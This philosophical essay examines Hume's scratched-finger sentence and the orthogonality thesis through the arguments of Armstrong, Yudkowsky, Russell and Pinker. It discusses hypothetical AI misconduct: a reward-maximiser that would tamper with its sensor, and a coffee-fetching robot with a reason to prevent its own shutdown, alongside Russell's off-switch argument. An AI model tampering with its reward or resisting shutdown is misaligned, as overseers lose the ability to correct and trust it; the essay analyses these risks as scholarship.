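Armstrong mentioned moral realism in the published paper but declined to discuss it, for two reasons. Philosophers disagree about both what the position means and whether it is true, and no experiment can currently settle the matter. He also wanted to answer a mainly empirical question: what motivations could people actually code into an AI? He hoped that studying machines would help with the philosophy too. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the detonation because people will die. Would an "ultra-smart bomb" behave differently? He thought people might learn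 which kinds of agent moral arguments could influence by studying increasingly efficient machines.

Armstrong could not entirely avoid the dispute, because some of the machines in his paper are impossible if the motivating-belief objection is right. He described ways of making such machines and asked which step would fail.

### A machine that accepts any reward

The first of these machines is AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It receives observations and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. It uses the weighted programs to predict the results of each course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

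Suppose someone wants AIXI to keep a certain finger from being scratched, whatever happens to the rest of the world. They attach a sensor to the finger and score the machine only on this, with one point for every hour without a scratch. AIXI will use all its powers of prediction to keep earning points. To give it a different task, they only need to change what earns points, because its way of predicting and planning stays the same. Armstrong concluded that in this extreme theoretical case the thesis seems true of any goal that someone can measure.

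In the draft, Armstrong had made a larger claim, that AIXI would work with any utility function, meaning any ranking of how the world might turn out. A commenter objected that AIXI can only maximise a signal it receives through its senses. Armstrong thanked the commenter and wrote of reward signals instead in the published paper. The correction matters because AIXI's goal, strictly speaking, is reward rather than an unscratched finger, and it would tamper with the sensor if that produced reward more reliably. A critic could say that every version of AIXI has the same final goal, reward, and that only the way to earn it varies. This weakens AIXI as evidence that intelligence can go with almost any goal. It does not support the view that intelligence brings kindness, since a machine that only maximises reward has no reason to be kind.

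AIXI is also impossible to build, because no computer could carry out its calculation. Armstrong noted that computable approximations would need enormous amounts of computing power. So he imagined AIXI, or something like it, using its vast intelligence to find the most effective design for a smaller machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue the same goal. He argued that if the design works in the thought experiment, the smaller machine can exist, even if nobody can build the designer.

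The argument depends on there being a good design to find. If no effective real-world machine could have the goal, a perfect designer would fail too. Armstrong's answer was to spell out what someone who denies the thesis would have to believe about some goal G:

- No efficient algorithm in the real world could have goal G, and a designer with unlimited intelligence who wanted to make one would fail.
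- A human society would also fail, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years and enormous resources.
- No training by rewards and no course of evolution could produce a highly efficient intelligence with goal G.
- A society with great resources that badly wanted to achieve G could not do it.

Armstrong found these claims extraordinarily strong, and thought the last contradicted everything people know about human nature. To address the possible objection that no decent society would want to design a machine with a terrible goal, he imagined a powerful, truthful being that promises great rewards for a design, threatens destruction for failure, and guarantees that nobody will ever run the machine.

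Armstrong admitted that the other claims all follow from the first, so the length of the list adds no independent evidence. A commenter on the draft pointed out that a denier needs to be right about only one goal out of a vast number, which is easier than it appears from the list. But a single exception would not much weaken a thesis about "more or less any" goal. To show that intelligent machines will be safe, the denier would have to rule out nearly every goal that is dangerous to people.

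### An Oracle joined to a machine with a goal

Armstrong's second construction avoids AIXI's trouble with rewards. An Oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world, such as what a certain policy would lead to. Suppose engineers connect an Oracle to an AI of ordinary human ability with goal G. The human-level AI thinks of possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would bring about, and takes the one that best accomplishes G. Armstrong argued that together they form a superintelligent AI with goal G.

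Armstrong argued separately that people who could build human-level AIs could give them a very wide range of goals. Human beings include religious saints and serial killers, and a digital copy of someone's brain would have that person's goals. To make an AI serve a goal G outside the human range, engineers could start with an AI whose overriding goal is to survive and add a simple monitor that erases it if it stops serving G. The AI would be like a man with a gun to his head, who may work hard at whatever the gunman orders and is no less intelligent for it.

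People who deny the thesis must then say that engineers could not build an Oracle, or that one of the other steps would fail. Armstrong thought the first option especially implausible, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions to plan, so it must already have the skill an Oracle needs. They would have to claim that only machines with certain goals can have this skill, and that these machines would lose it if their goals changed.

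The arrangement closely resembles Hume's account of the man with toothache. The Oracle supplies knowledge of causes, as the man's reason does, and the human-level AI supplies the desire. Armstrong did not draw this comparison, and his argument does not depend on it. Hume was describing how every human mind works, but Armstrong needs only a machine that engineers have built this way.

One weak point is that an AI of human ability might never think of the cleverest actions. The Oracle would then never assess them, and the pair would fall short of superintelligence unless the Oracle could also propose plans. Wei Dai raised a more practical doubt in the comments on Armstrong's (2012) post, *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*. Perhaps the only workable ways to build a superintelligence, such as evolving one or letting digital copies of very clever people modify themselves,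 would severely restrict its goals. Attempts to build Oracles might get nowhere until someone already had a superintelligence. This could be true even if the orthogonality thesis is correct about what is possible in principle, but it would make the thesis a poorer guide to what people will build.

### A thesis that is false if taken literally

Armstrong said that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He made much the same exceptions as Bostrom, but included them in a narrower thesis: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal would be too complex if, for example, describing it took five planets' worth of material, or the agent needed twenty years each time it checked what the goal was.

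Armstrong thought his arguments made the restricted thesis more likely for machines that people could actually build, but he did not consider it proved. For those machines, he set out to prove a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what an agent's final goals could be. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises his paper for leaving unclear whether it claims only theoretical possibility or something more. Armstrong did separate the two claims openly, but a reader could easily take "extremely little constraint" to mean that all goals are about equally likely, which he did not argue. He expected the first AIs to come from particular teams with particular aims, and saw the thesis mainly as a warning to those teams not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

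Hume's claim needs none of these exceptions, because they limit which agents can exist or last, and he was not writing about that. A man who wants to be stupid may get his wish, but on Hume's account the wish was never contrary to reason.

### Hume as a precedent

Armstrong cites Hume as a precedent in a single sentence, and none of the paper's arguments depend on it. He uses none of Hume's examples, though the scratched finger would have been a vivid illustration.

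A premise from Hume might have been useful in the discussion of the draft. One commenter suggested that an AI might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead it to decide that some particular goal was the right one. A strict Humean could have replied that reasoning cannot establish that a final goal is right. Armstrong instead asked why the ability should have that effect, and whether the suggestion would sound as plausible if the commenter had written "mathematical ability". The commenter answered that philosophers dislike arbitrariness and might come to reject arbitrary goals. Armstrong claimed only that this was very unlikely, not that it was impossible, but the commenter thought even "very unlikely" was too strong.

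## How does Yudkowsky use the scratched-finger sentence?

Armstrong and Bostrom refer to Hume without quoting the scratched-finger sentence, but it appears in an unfinished draft attached to a third account of the thesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, wrote the article for Arbital, a now-closed website of explanatory articles. His main example is a machine, nicknamed Clippy, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

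The draft has the heading "Hume's Guillotine", a common name for the is-ought distinction. It matches the thesis to a principle of Hume's and gives the scratched-finger sentence as one of his statements of that principle. In the restatement that follows, an agent that would rather see the world destroyed than Hume's finger scratched "is not thereby impeded from forming accurate models of the world", and it can search just as well for policies (ways of acting) that bring about one outcome or another.

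### Where the quotation comes from

The current version of the article, last updated in February 2025, does not include the scratched-finger sentence. Its section on the is-ought distinction does include Hume's complaint about authors who slip from "is" to "ought".

The draft survives in the article's revision history, and a mirror site's copy of Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* has a longer text of it. In that copy, the is-ought section is in the finished article and the draft comes after the article's end, so the section did not simply replace the draft. The draft contains unfinished sentences and notes on what to write next. According to Arbital's guide to its markup, authors could leave each other comments in a page's source that were hidden from readers. The draft was probably such a comment, in which case most visitors to Arbital never saw it.

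Yudkowsky is the most likely author. He made eight of the ten most recent revisions, and the draft shares its examples and much of its wording with the finished is-ought section. But other people also edited the article, and the history includes the passage in the changed text without showing who changed it or when. One of the draft's notes also refers to Yudkowsky by name, though he may have been writing in the style of an encyclopedia.

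The draft's dates are also uncertain. It may go back to about January 2016, because it places Hume's argument second among the arguments for the thesis, as Yudkowsky did that month when he replied to a critic in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (Geraschenko, 2016). The finished article places it fourth. The draft was probably still in the source in November 2023, because the mirror's copy includes a small change of wording whose size exactly matches that of an edit Yudkowsky made that month. Nothing shows when the draft was removed from the source, or that anyone removed the quotation because they had come to doubt it.

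The January 2016 reply is also the earliest dated evidence of Hume in the article. Yudkowsky argued in essays from 2008 that no argument would persuade every possible mind, but the article's discussion of Hume does not refer to those essays, so it gives no reason to trace the quotation back to them.

### What the restatement changes

Hume's sentence is about whether a preference is a mistake, while the restatement is about whether the preference interferes with anything. Neither claim implies the other. Parfit could call the preference irrational and still accept the restatement. A man who wants to be stupid makes no mistake on Hume's account, but his preference will soon make him forecast badly.

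The word "thereby" limits the restatement to the claim that preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger does not in itself make a man dull. A man with that preference may still be dull for other reasons.

Engineers could in principle test this by giving two otherwise identical machines different goals and comparing their forecasts, but no such test could show that Hume was wrong about what is contrary to reason. Yudkowsky presents the thesis as a descriptive claim about computer science, and he is dismissive of definitions of intelligence that require reasonable ends. If a machine can build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, he thinks it makes no practical difference whether philosophers call the machine intelligent.

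Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is only that some possible agent has the goal of making paperclips, since people could work out how to make lots of them. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of anything about itself. To explain the strong form, he imagines aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty planning how to make a great many, and they would remember to grow food in the meantime. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same practical questions, so it should be able to answer them at least as well as an equally intelligent person working for the money.

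The same test applies to Hume's finger. If aliens offered to pay an engineer to keep it unscratched at any cost to the world, she might refuse in horror, but she could still see how to do it. The strong form fails only if an agent that cared about nothing except the finger would need a defect to keep it from noticing how pointless its goal was, and that defect would make it worse at planning than the engineer. Yudkowsky excludes goals that nobody could achieve even if paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

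In comments preserved on Arbital, Yudkowsky put a rough figure on "not impeded". He would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and have about as advanced technology. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, on which any gap in efficiency would have to shrink towards zero as agents became more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high even if 50% efficiency were enough, although he would then have called the thesis very likely. One of his reasons was that, at some level of organisation, an agent's behaviour may have to reflect its goal, so a complicated goal would take at least slightly more resources to pursue than a simple one. This objection applies more to human values than to making paperclips or protecting a single finger.

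### Two agents with the same forecasts

For example, suppose action A leads to a scratched finger with probability 0.9 and to the destruction of the world with probability 0.1. For action B, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Two agents accept these probabilities and score a scratch at −1, but the first scores destruction at −1,000,000 and the second scores it at 0. Each agent multiplies each outcome's score by its probability, adds the results and takes the action with the higher total.

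| Action | Probability of a scratch | Probability of destruction | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −100,000.9 | −0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −800,000.2 | −0.2 |

The first agent chooses A and the second chooses B, though they agree about what will happen and either could do the other's calculations.

The choice between A and B depends only on the preference in Hume's sentence, not on the million. Switching from A to B lowers the probability of a scratch by 0.7 and raises the probability of destruction by 0.7. An agent will therefore choose A if it considers destruction even slightly worse than a scratch, and B if it considers destruction slightly less bad.

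So a different preference can lead to a different action without changing any forecast. But both agents in the example are given the probabilities, and a real agent would have to work them out. To do that, it would have to choose which experiments to run and which questions to use its computing power on, and those choices seem to need some kind of ranking. The first agent has good reason to study what might destroy the world, while the second will study it only as far as it affects the finger. After a few years, they might disagree about the probabilities.

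The draft acknowledges this difficulty, conceding that the argument needs "a bit more". It then brings in instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate steps useful, but the sentence breaks off before explaining how this would help.

In the finished article, Yudkowsky answers a possible objection that Clippy would fall behind more curious agents because it would stare at paperclips and never study electromagnetism. He replies that a critic who says this claims to know a better way of making paperclips than Clippy does. If Clippy plans at least as well as the critic, it will also see that electromagnetism is useful, and will study it even without curiosity.

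This is convincing for a goal as demanding as filling the universe with paperclips, but avoiding a scratched finger may be a much less demanding goal. An agent that doesn't mind the end of the world might find a quick way to bring it about, and then have no use for further science. It would know less than the paperclip maximizer, but it would be no worse at finding things out when it had a reason to.

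### From the finger to the is-ought distinction

Hume put the scratched finger and the is-ought distinction in different books of the *Treatise*, and they answer different questions. The draft in Arbital's source treats both as expressions of one principle and joins them in an example. If an agent takes action 1, the whole world will be destroyed except for Hume's little finger. If it takes action 2, the finger will be scratched. (Sparing the finger removes the awkwardness that the end of the world would normally be bad for fingers too.)

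Both statements are predictions, as factual as saying that a sponge will get wet if someone pours water on it. They don't imply that either action is worse. That conclusion requires another premise, which could rank the outcomes (destroying the world is worse than scratching the finger) or the actions (any action that destroys the world is worse than any action that doesn't).

The example illustrates the is-ought distinction well but gives little support to the scratched-finger sentence. A philosopher can accept the distinction and still hold that reason supplies the missing premise. Even if reason does supply that premise, the restatement holds, because someone who rejects the premise may still predict well.

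In the finished article, Yudkowsky says the orthogonality thesis needs only "a much weaker version of Hume's thesis". He treats words such as "better" and "should" as referring to an ordering of actions and outcomes. "It is better to go outside" ranks going outside above staying in, while "it is sunny" does not rank anything. The weaker version is that some statements do not mention this ordering, and that people can settle them by observing the world and reasoning from other such statements. Yudkowsky leaves open what the ordering is and whether Hume was right that nobody can derive it from facts alone.

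This weaker version allows values to depend on facts to any degree. Whether it is better to go out may depend on whether the sun is shining, but a person can check whether it is shining without first deciding whether to go out. A philosopher who thinks that facts about pleasure and pain settle what people ought to do can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky needs here. Bostrom similarly wanted readers to be able to accept the orthogonality thesis without accepting the Humean theory of motivation.

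Inquiry may never be entirely free of "ought", since a good scientist thinks she ought to prefer simpler explanations and ought not to throw away awkward results. But these standards rank beliefs and methods, and an agent can follow them whatever it ultimately wants. Even the agent that cares only about its finger has good reason to keep awkward results, because false beliefs about sharp objects lead to scratches.

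### Two pictures of the paperclip machine

Yudkowsky offers two ways of relating the is-ought distinction to Clippy. In the simpler one, Clippy ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, whereas people rank them by how good they are. Since people can think about facts separately from values, Clippy can be excellent at predicting how many paperclips each policy leads to. When it takes a woman apart for her atoms, it is using a ranking that leaves out the value of her life, rather than concluding that her life has little value.

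He thinks this picture can lead people to a bad argument. If Clippy has something like a value system, one can ask why such an intelligent machine doesn't see that goodness is better justified than paperclips. And if it doesn't see this, perhaps goodness isn't better justified. Yudkowsky considers replying that justification is another ordering that Clippy doesn't use either. But that reply still encourages people to imagine Clippy in a debate, defending its own standard of justification against theirs.

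In what Yudkowsky calls the deeper picture, Clippy consists entirely of factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action will lead to and which action would produce a large number of them. The answers are simply true or false. Even when Clippy rewrites its own program, it evaluates the new code only by how many paperclips will result, never by whether the code is justified. Watching Clippy can therefore teach people which programs produce paperclips, but not whether making paperclips is as well justified as doing good. Similarly, nobody treats the lack of moral judgments from a pocket calculator as evidence that murder is acceptable. Yudkowsky uses this picture to show that the thesis does not require moral relativism.

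The second agent in the example above fits this picture. It scores destruction at 0, so it only has to work out which action makes a scratch less likely, and that is a question of fact. It need not believe that the end of the world is good, or even unimportant.

Yudkowsky's account of Clippy is also close to Hume's argument for the scratched-finger sentence, although Yudkowsky does not make the comparison. Hume held that a passion cannot be false because it does not represent anything. In Yudkowsky's account, Clippy's drive to make paperclips does not represent anything as good, so the drive cannot be a mistake about value.

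But Hume would have thought that a machine made only of factual questions lacked anything to turn its answers into actions. His merchant had no use for arithmetic until he wanted to pay a debt, and Clippy could likewise know exactly which action yields the most paperclips and do nothing. The draft assumes an agent "whose nature is just to output actions" that score highly in expected paperclips, and this nature plays the role that a passion plays in Hume. Yudkowsky's account is compatible with this if it describes only what Clippy thinks about. The questions are all factual, and the engineers' design determines which answers Clippy acts on.

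### How much Yudkowsky rests on Hume

Yudkowsky did not think Hume's argument was enough by itself. Geraschenko had objected that the arguments for the thesis prove too much. If the variety of possible minds shows that a powerful agent could want paperclips, it should also show that one could have circular preferences, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. Many people think a powerful agent could not have such preferences. Geraschenko compared the reasoning to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers.

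Yudkowsky answered that the article then listed six arguments, each stronger than the one before. The first two were the variety of minds and "Humean freedom of preference". He called these two "strong intuition-pumps in the correct direction" and accepted that they might prove too much if people applied them carelessly. Their purpose was to unsettle people who begin by asking what this strange new species, AI, will want.

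The third argument was that an agent will resist any change to its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Geraschenko replied that this shows only that agents will try to keep their preferences. They might not be able to become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

The draft contains a sharper version of the same worry, that arguments like these might also show that there are intelligent minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. One argument inspired by Hume seems open to this charge. The argument is that whenever a mind ranks curing cancer above making paperclips, something in the mind causes it to, and engineers could build another mind in which that cause was different. The same is true of judgments about arithmetic. A sceptic could accept the argument and still expect the resulting minds to be badly handicapped.

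The draft's better argument is that orderings of outcomes are not properties of matter. There is no ranking "among the quarks", so engineers can change how an agent ranks actions without affecting how it predicts quarks. But if they made its arithmetic wrong, the agent would miscalculate the totals in the table and end up with more scratches than it needed to, which is a failure by its own standard. The agent that is indifferent to the end of the world makes no such mistake. Some moral realists would reject the premise about matter because they think goodness is a natural property, like health. They could still accept the conclusion if an agent can detect goodness and be unmoved by it.

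Yudkowsky is less accommodating than Bostrom toward the view that knowing what is right would move any being that understood it. He calls this view universalist moral internalism and writes that the orthogonality thesis flatly contradicts it. A defender of the view might say that Clippy does not truly understand what is right, even if it can predict with extreme accuracy everything people will say and think about morality. Bostrom had relied on a similar possibility when he suggested that an intelligent machine might lack the moral beliefs that would move it. Yudkowsky lists the defender's reply as a "No True Scotsman" move, meaning that it saves a general claim by redefining the exceptions. Clippy makes just as many paperclips whether or not its grasp of morality counts as understanding.

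Most modern internalists hold the milder view that people who sincerely call an act right are motivated to do it. A reader commenting on Arbital pointed out that this view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis and that Hume was an internalist himself.

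## Do Russell and later writers on AI risk quote the sentence?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cites Hume when defending the orthogonality thesis in *Human Compatible* (2019, p. 167), but for the is-ought distinction, not the scratched finger. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks fears of AI are overblown, quotes the scratched-finger sentence in *Rationality* (2021), but in a discussion of human morality. When he debated AI with Russell in 2020, he used a different line of Hume's.

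### What Russell takes from Hume

Russell was answering people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to find the right goals for itself. He thought they assumed that a machine could perceive objectives in the world. By Russell's account, Hume concluded that it is a mistake to try to deduce "moral imperatives" from "natural facts". Russell gave the example of a chess set. Nobody can tell from the board and pieces that the goal is checkmate, because people can use the same set to play suicide chess, where the aim is to lose. He then introduced the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom's version of "the same underlying idea".

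Russell's summary is a little loose. He wrote that Hume called this the is-ought problem, but that name came later, and Hume discussed the step from "is" to "ought" in only one paragraph. Russell's talk of perceiving objectives better fits the paragraph before it, where Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side and says the reader will not find the vice among the facts until he notices his own disapproval.

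In an endnote, Russell cites the whole *Treatise* as published by John Noon in 1738. Noon published only the first two books, and Thomas Longman published the third. Taken strictly, then, the citation covers the scratched-finger passage but not the is-ought paragraph. This is surely an accident, since Russell describes the *Treatise* there as a work on whether people can perceive moral obligations in the natural world. The index lists Hume in only one other place, an appendix on learning from experience. The topic there is induction, so the scratched finger is unlikely to appear.

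Russell went further in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a magazine article drawn from the book. He left out the is-ought distinction and the chess set, and wrote that Hume "refuted" the idea that intelligence brings the right goals with it. He added that Bostrom "presents Hume's position as an orthogonality thesis". Anyone who read only the article would think the thesis was Hume's own, but Bostrom wrote that it does not presuppose Hume's theory of motivation. "Refuted" is also too strong, because even if nobody can deduce goals from facts, intelligent minds might still come to share goals in another way, such as through feelings they all develop.

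Skeptic magazine's programme notes for Russell's 2020 conversation with the writer Michael Shermer, *Stuart Russell — Human Compatible*, list Hume's "Is-Ought" as a topic and call it a naturalistic fallacy, a term that G. E. Moore introduced in 1903. The magazine wrote the notes, so they don't show how Russell put the point. When Russell sketched the history of the idea himself, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he began with Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. In Aristotle's example, a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal.

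### Why Russell needs the point

Russell wants to change how engineers build AI. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds ways to achieve it. He said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that giving the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than people would set up a kind of chess match, which people would lose. Engineers could keep the standard model if an intelligent machine would correct a bad objective by itself, but Russell uses Hume and Bostrom to argue that they can't count on this.

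He adds two arguments. The first is that a rational agent has no evident reason to abandon its objective for a "right" one. In the 2020 conversation, he asked why an agent would start to change its objectives when it can expect to fail at its present ones as a result. He called this a puzzle because people do change what they want as they grow up. The second argument is that a right objective would have to be one that humans and iron-eating bacteria agree on. This is much weaker, because moral realists do not think that moral truths depend on bacteria agreeing with them, any more than the truths of arithmetic do.

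Russell also appeals to ordinary engineering. Making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by seventeen, and learning systems that maximise a reward will accept any reward signal. He writes that for people who work in the standard model, the thesis is "just a given". The car example shows that driving skill and destination are separate in a machine whose knowledge is limited to roads, but a critic of the thesis would want a harder case, such as a car intelligent enough to know that its passenger is on his way to commit a murder.

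The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected along these lines. He thought a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that people had set without understanding that it was causing them problems. Russell answers that the machine may well understand this. If people left something they value out of its goals, it can know that they are upset and still not count that as a problem. Brooks's objection concerns only what the machine understands, so it does not rule out this case.

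Yet Russell drew on the objection in his own proposal. It does seem stupid for a machine to change the colour of the sky as a side effect and ignore everyone's distress. He thinks this is because people care about what others want and know that their knowledge of it is incomplete. Skill at planning doesn't guarantee either trait, so he proposes building both into machines. The machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do.

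This does not get an "ought" from an "is", though it may look that way because the machine finds out what to do by watching the world. Russell cites a paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues on inferring people's preferences from the state in which they have left their surroundings. An unbroken vase on a narrow shelf, for instance, suggests that someone has been careful with it. From this the machine learns a fact about the household, that its members want the vase whole. It acts on the fact only because its designers gave it the goal of satisfying the household's preferences. Russell makes the same point when he considers whether machines would pick up the vices of the people they study and replies that criminologists do not become criminals.

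His off-switch example shows how much the robot's behavior depends on that built-in want. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 40 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −60. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 points. If it waits, and she switches it off whenever the plan would harm her, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 = 24. Russell proves that under these conditions waiting is never worse than going ahead, and is better unless the robot is already certain that she will like the plan.

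The proof assumes that the owner judges correctly, that waiting has no downside, and that the robot's score depends on what she wants. A robot whose score depended only on scratches to one finger would not have this reason to let her reach the switch.

### Pinker and the same premise

Pinker separates intelligence from goals as firmly as Russell does, but concludes that there is less to fear. In a 2015 essay that Russell quotes, Pinker wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He argued that people who imagine robots deposing their masters project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, a machine could be fully capable of solving problems and have no wish to dominate anyone. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, similarly said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone built it in.

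In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker credited Hume with separating intelligence from goals. He cited the line about reason being the slave of the passions, which he explained as meaning that reason cannot specify the goals it serves. He said that what people want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions". He expected Russell to agree that intelligence does not imply any particular goals, at least not by definition.

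Russell agrees with Pinker that intelligence brings no goals with it. This means that a clever machine need not want power, which is Pinker's point, but also that it need not care about people, which is Russell's.

To conclude from this that AI could be dangerous, Russell needs a further premise, that a machine will seek power and survival as means to almost any goal people give it. His example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even if nobody built in a fear of death, the robot has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because "it's hard to fetch the coffee if you're dead". Leaving out the alpha-male psychology would therefore not be enough to prevent the danger.

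Hume's account of motivation fits this reply rather well, though Russell does not say so. Hume's man with toothache came to want a dentist only because he wanted the pain to stop. The account supports Pinker's claim that reason supplies no final goals, but it also describes how a harmless final goal can produce wants that nobody put there. It does not settle how far a machine would go in pursuing them. A robot that can get coffee in two minutes may have little use for more power, while one with an open-ended task, such as making as much money as possible, always has some use for it.

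Russell also quotes another of Pinker's arguments, that it is inconceivable for an AI to be brilliant enough to rewire brains and yet "so imbecilic" that it caused havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker considers weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means to be part of intelligence. Russell answers that the standard model handles perfectly well any conflicts between the goals a machine has been given, and that the trouble comes from concerns left out of those goals.

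In the Mindscape podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell described a passenger who asks a car to take her to the airport. If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, she does not want the car to plunge into the bay and try to swim. An intelligent car could surely work this out, as Pinker would insist. But it will act on what she meant only if its goal is to do what she meant, and not just to reach the airport. Pinker himself separates wanting something from being able to get it, so he can't assume that a car that understands her will have that goal.

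Pinker can say that engineers will supply it. That hope is reasonable and close to Russell's own proposal, but it is a prediction about engineers and isn't based on Hume. Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with serious risks from AI. Russell replied in his magazine article that the same culture produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming, and that when it does work, it is because people point out what might go wrong. The two men therefore disagree about how readily ordinary goals lead to dangerous means and how far to trust designers to prevent this.

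### The scratched finger in *Rationality*

Pinker quotes the scratched-finger sentence near the start of a passage that Persuasion published separately as *Why It Is Rational To Be Good*. He introduces it as the source of the saying that nobody can get an "ought" from an "is", which conflates two ideas from different books of the *Treatise*. He then allows that Hume "may have been technically correct", on "very, very narrow" grounds. He paraphrases the destruction of the whole world as "global genocide", which changes the example somewhat, because genocide is a crime against others, while the destruction of the world would also kill the man who prefers it.

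Pinker also mentions one of the companion examples. He says Hume thought it no more contrary to reason to prefer pain, poverty and loneliness to their opposites. In Hume's example, a man chooses his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. Pinker leaves out the stranger, which makes the example look like a mere preference for misery.

Pinker answers Hume by adding two assumptions, that people prefer good things to happen to them and that they live among others whose help they need. Anyone in that position will say "you must not hurt me", but can't then add "but I can hurt you" and expect to be taken seriously, because "me" refers to whoever is speaking and so gives no logical reason to favor one speaker over another. Self-interest, social life and this impartiality together lead to something like the Golden Rule.

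Hume could accept much of this argument, since it begins from things people want. It also works only on someone who tries to justify himself. The man who would let the world end to save his finger can keep that preference without defending it or claiming that his finger matters more than anyone else's.

Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Nautilus printed as *It's Not Irrational to Party Like It's 1999* (2021), Pinker gives reason a larger part than Hume did. He writes that when a person's goals conflict, as when someone wants both cheesecake and good health, the person must use rationality to choose between them. Hume would say that we can use reason to learn what the cheesecake will do, but that the stronger desire determines what we choose. Hume's third example is such a case, a man who wants his lesser good more than his greater good.

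Pinker made a related claim in a 2021 New York Times interview, *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong*, crediting Hume with the view that there is no rational argument for preferring health to sickness. In the *Enquiry*, though, the man in Hume's example can give a reason for wanting health but not for hating pain.

Pinker does not apply his reply to the scratched finger to machines, and it would be hard to do so. He defends his two assumptions by saying that real reasoners evolved, have fragile bodies that must avoid injury, and depend on their communities. The only exceptions he mentions are "disembodied rational angels". An AI did not evolve that way, and a sufficiently powerful one might not need anybody's cooperation. One reader of the excerpt objected that, on Pinker's argument, the less a person depends on others, the less moral he has to be to remain rational.

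## Does the passage support the orthogonality thesis?

Pinker and Hume disagree about whether a preference is rational, but a machine could have the preference whichever of them is right. The scratched-finger sentence is likewise about which preferences reason can fault, while the orthogonality thesis is about which agents can exist. Hume could therefore be right even if nobody could ever have the preference he describes, and the machines the thesis describes could be possible even if they were irrational.

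### How each claim could be true without the other

Hume's sentence does not imply the orthogonality thesis, because it is compatible with a psychological law that would make the thesis false. Suppose that no possible mind could predict people well without sympathy, which in the *Treatise* is a process in which believing that someone has a feeling produces a similar feeling (Millgram 1995, *Was Hume a Humean?*). A machine that could foresee what people would do would then also share their distress, and might always come to want it to stop. If so, no highly intelligent agent could prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, and the thesis would be false of every goal that requires indifference to suffering. Hume's sentence would still be true, because feelings, not reason, would rule out the preference. There is little reason to believe in such a law, since con men predict people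 well enough without sympathizing with them, but the implication fails if the law is even possible.

The orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong and it is irrational to prefer the world's destruction to a scratch. Capable people often have irrational attitudes. A surgeon who refuses to operate on Friday the thirteenth may still be an excellent surgeon, and a brilliant engineer could have an irrational final goal. Bostrom makes the same point about Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays.

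### The missing premise

To get from Hume to the thesis, one has to add a premise about how intelligence affects goals. The argument could go like this:

1. No final goal is contrary to reason, unless it rests on a false belief.
2. Greater intelligence can rule out a final goal only by showing that it is contrary to reason.
3. So greater intelligence rules out no final goal, unless the goal rests on a false belief.

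The first premise is roughly Hume's. The second isn't in the scratched-finger passage, and it has exceptions that Bostrom and Armstrong both accept, such as the agent that wants to be stupid. If sympathy worked as imagined above, it would be a much larger exception. Under competition, machines whose goals lead them to gather knowledge and keep their options open might also outlast machines that only count sand, without anyone showing that counting sand is a mistaken goal. That would affect which goals are common more than which are possible.

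Hume expected a passion founded on a false belief to give way to the truth. On his account, a machine whose final goal is to please Zeus should lose this goal when it becomes intelligent enough to discover that there is no Zeus. He also wrote, in a line that Millgram quotes, that a desire vanishes once people learn that they cannot satisfy it. So Hume expected knowledge to change some of the things people want for their own sake. Neither point rules out the sand-counting machine, because the sand on Boracay exists and a machine can count it.

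The passage can answer one objection to the thesis, which is that a superintelligent machine would give up a destructive goal because reason condemns it. The objection holds only if reason does condemn the goal, the machine would discover this, and the discovery would change what it does. In the passage, Hume denies the first condition. Bostrom's suggestions about missing moral beliefs and overriding desires address the other two, so he can answer the objection without Hume.

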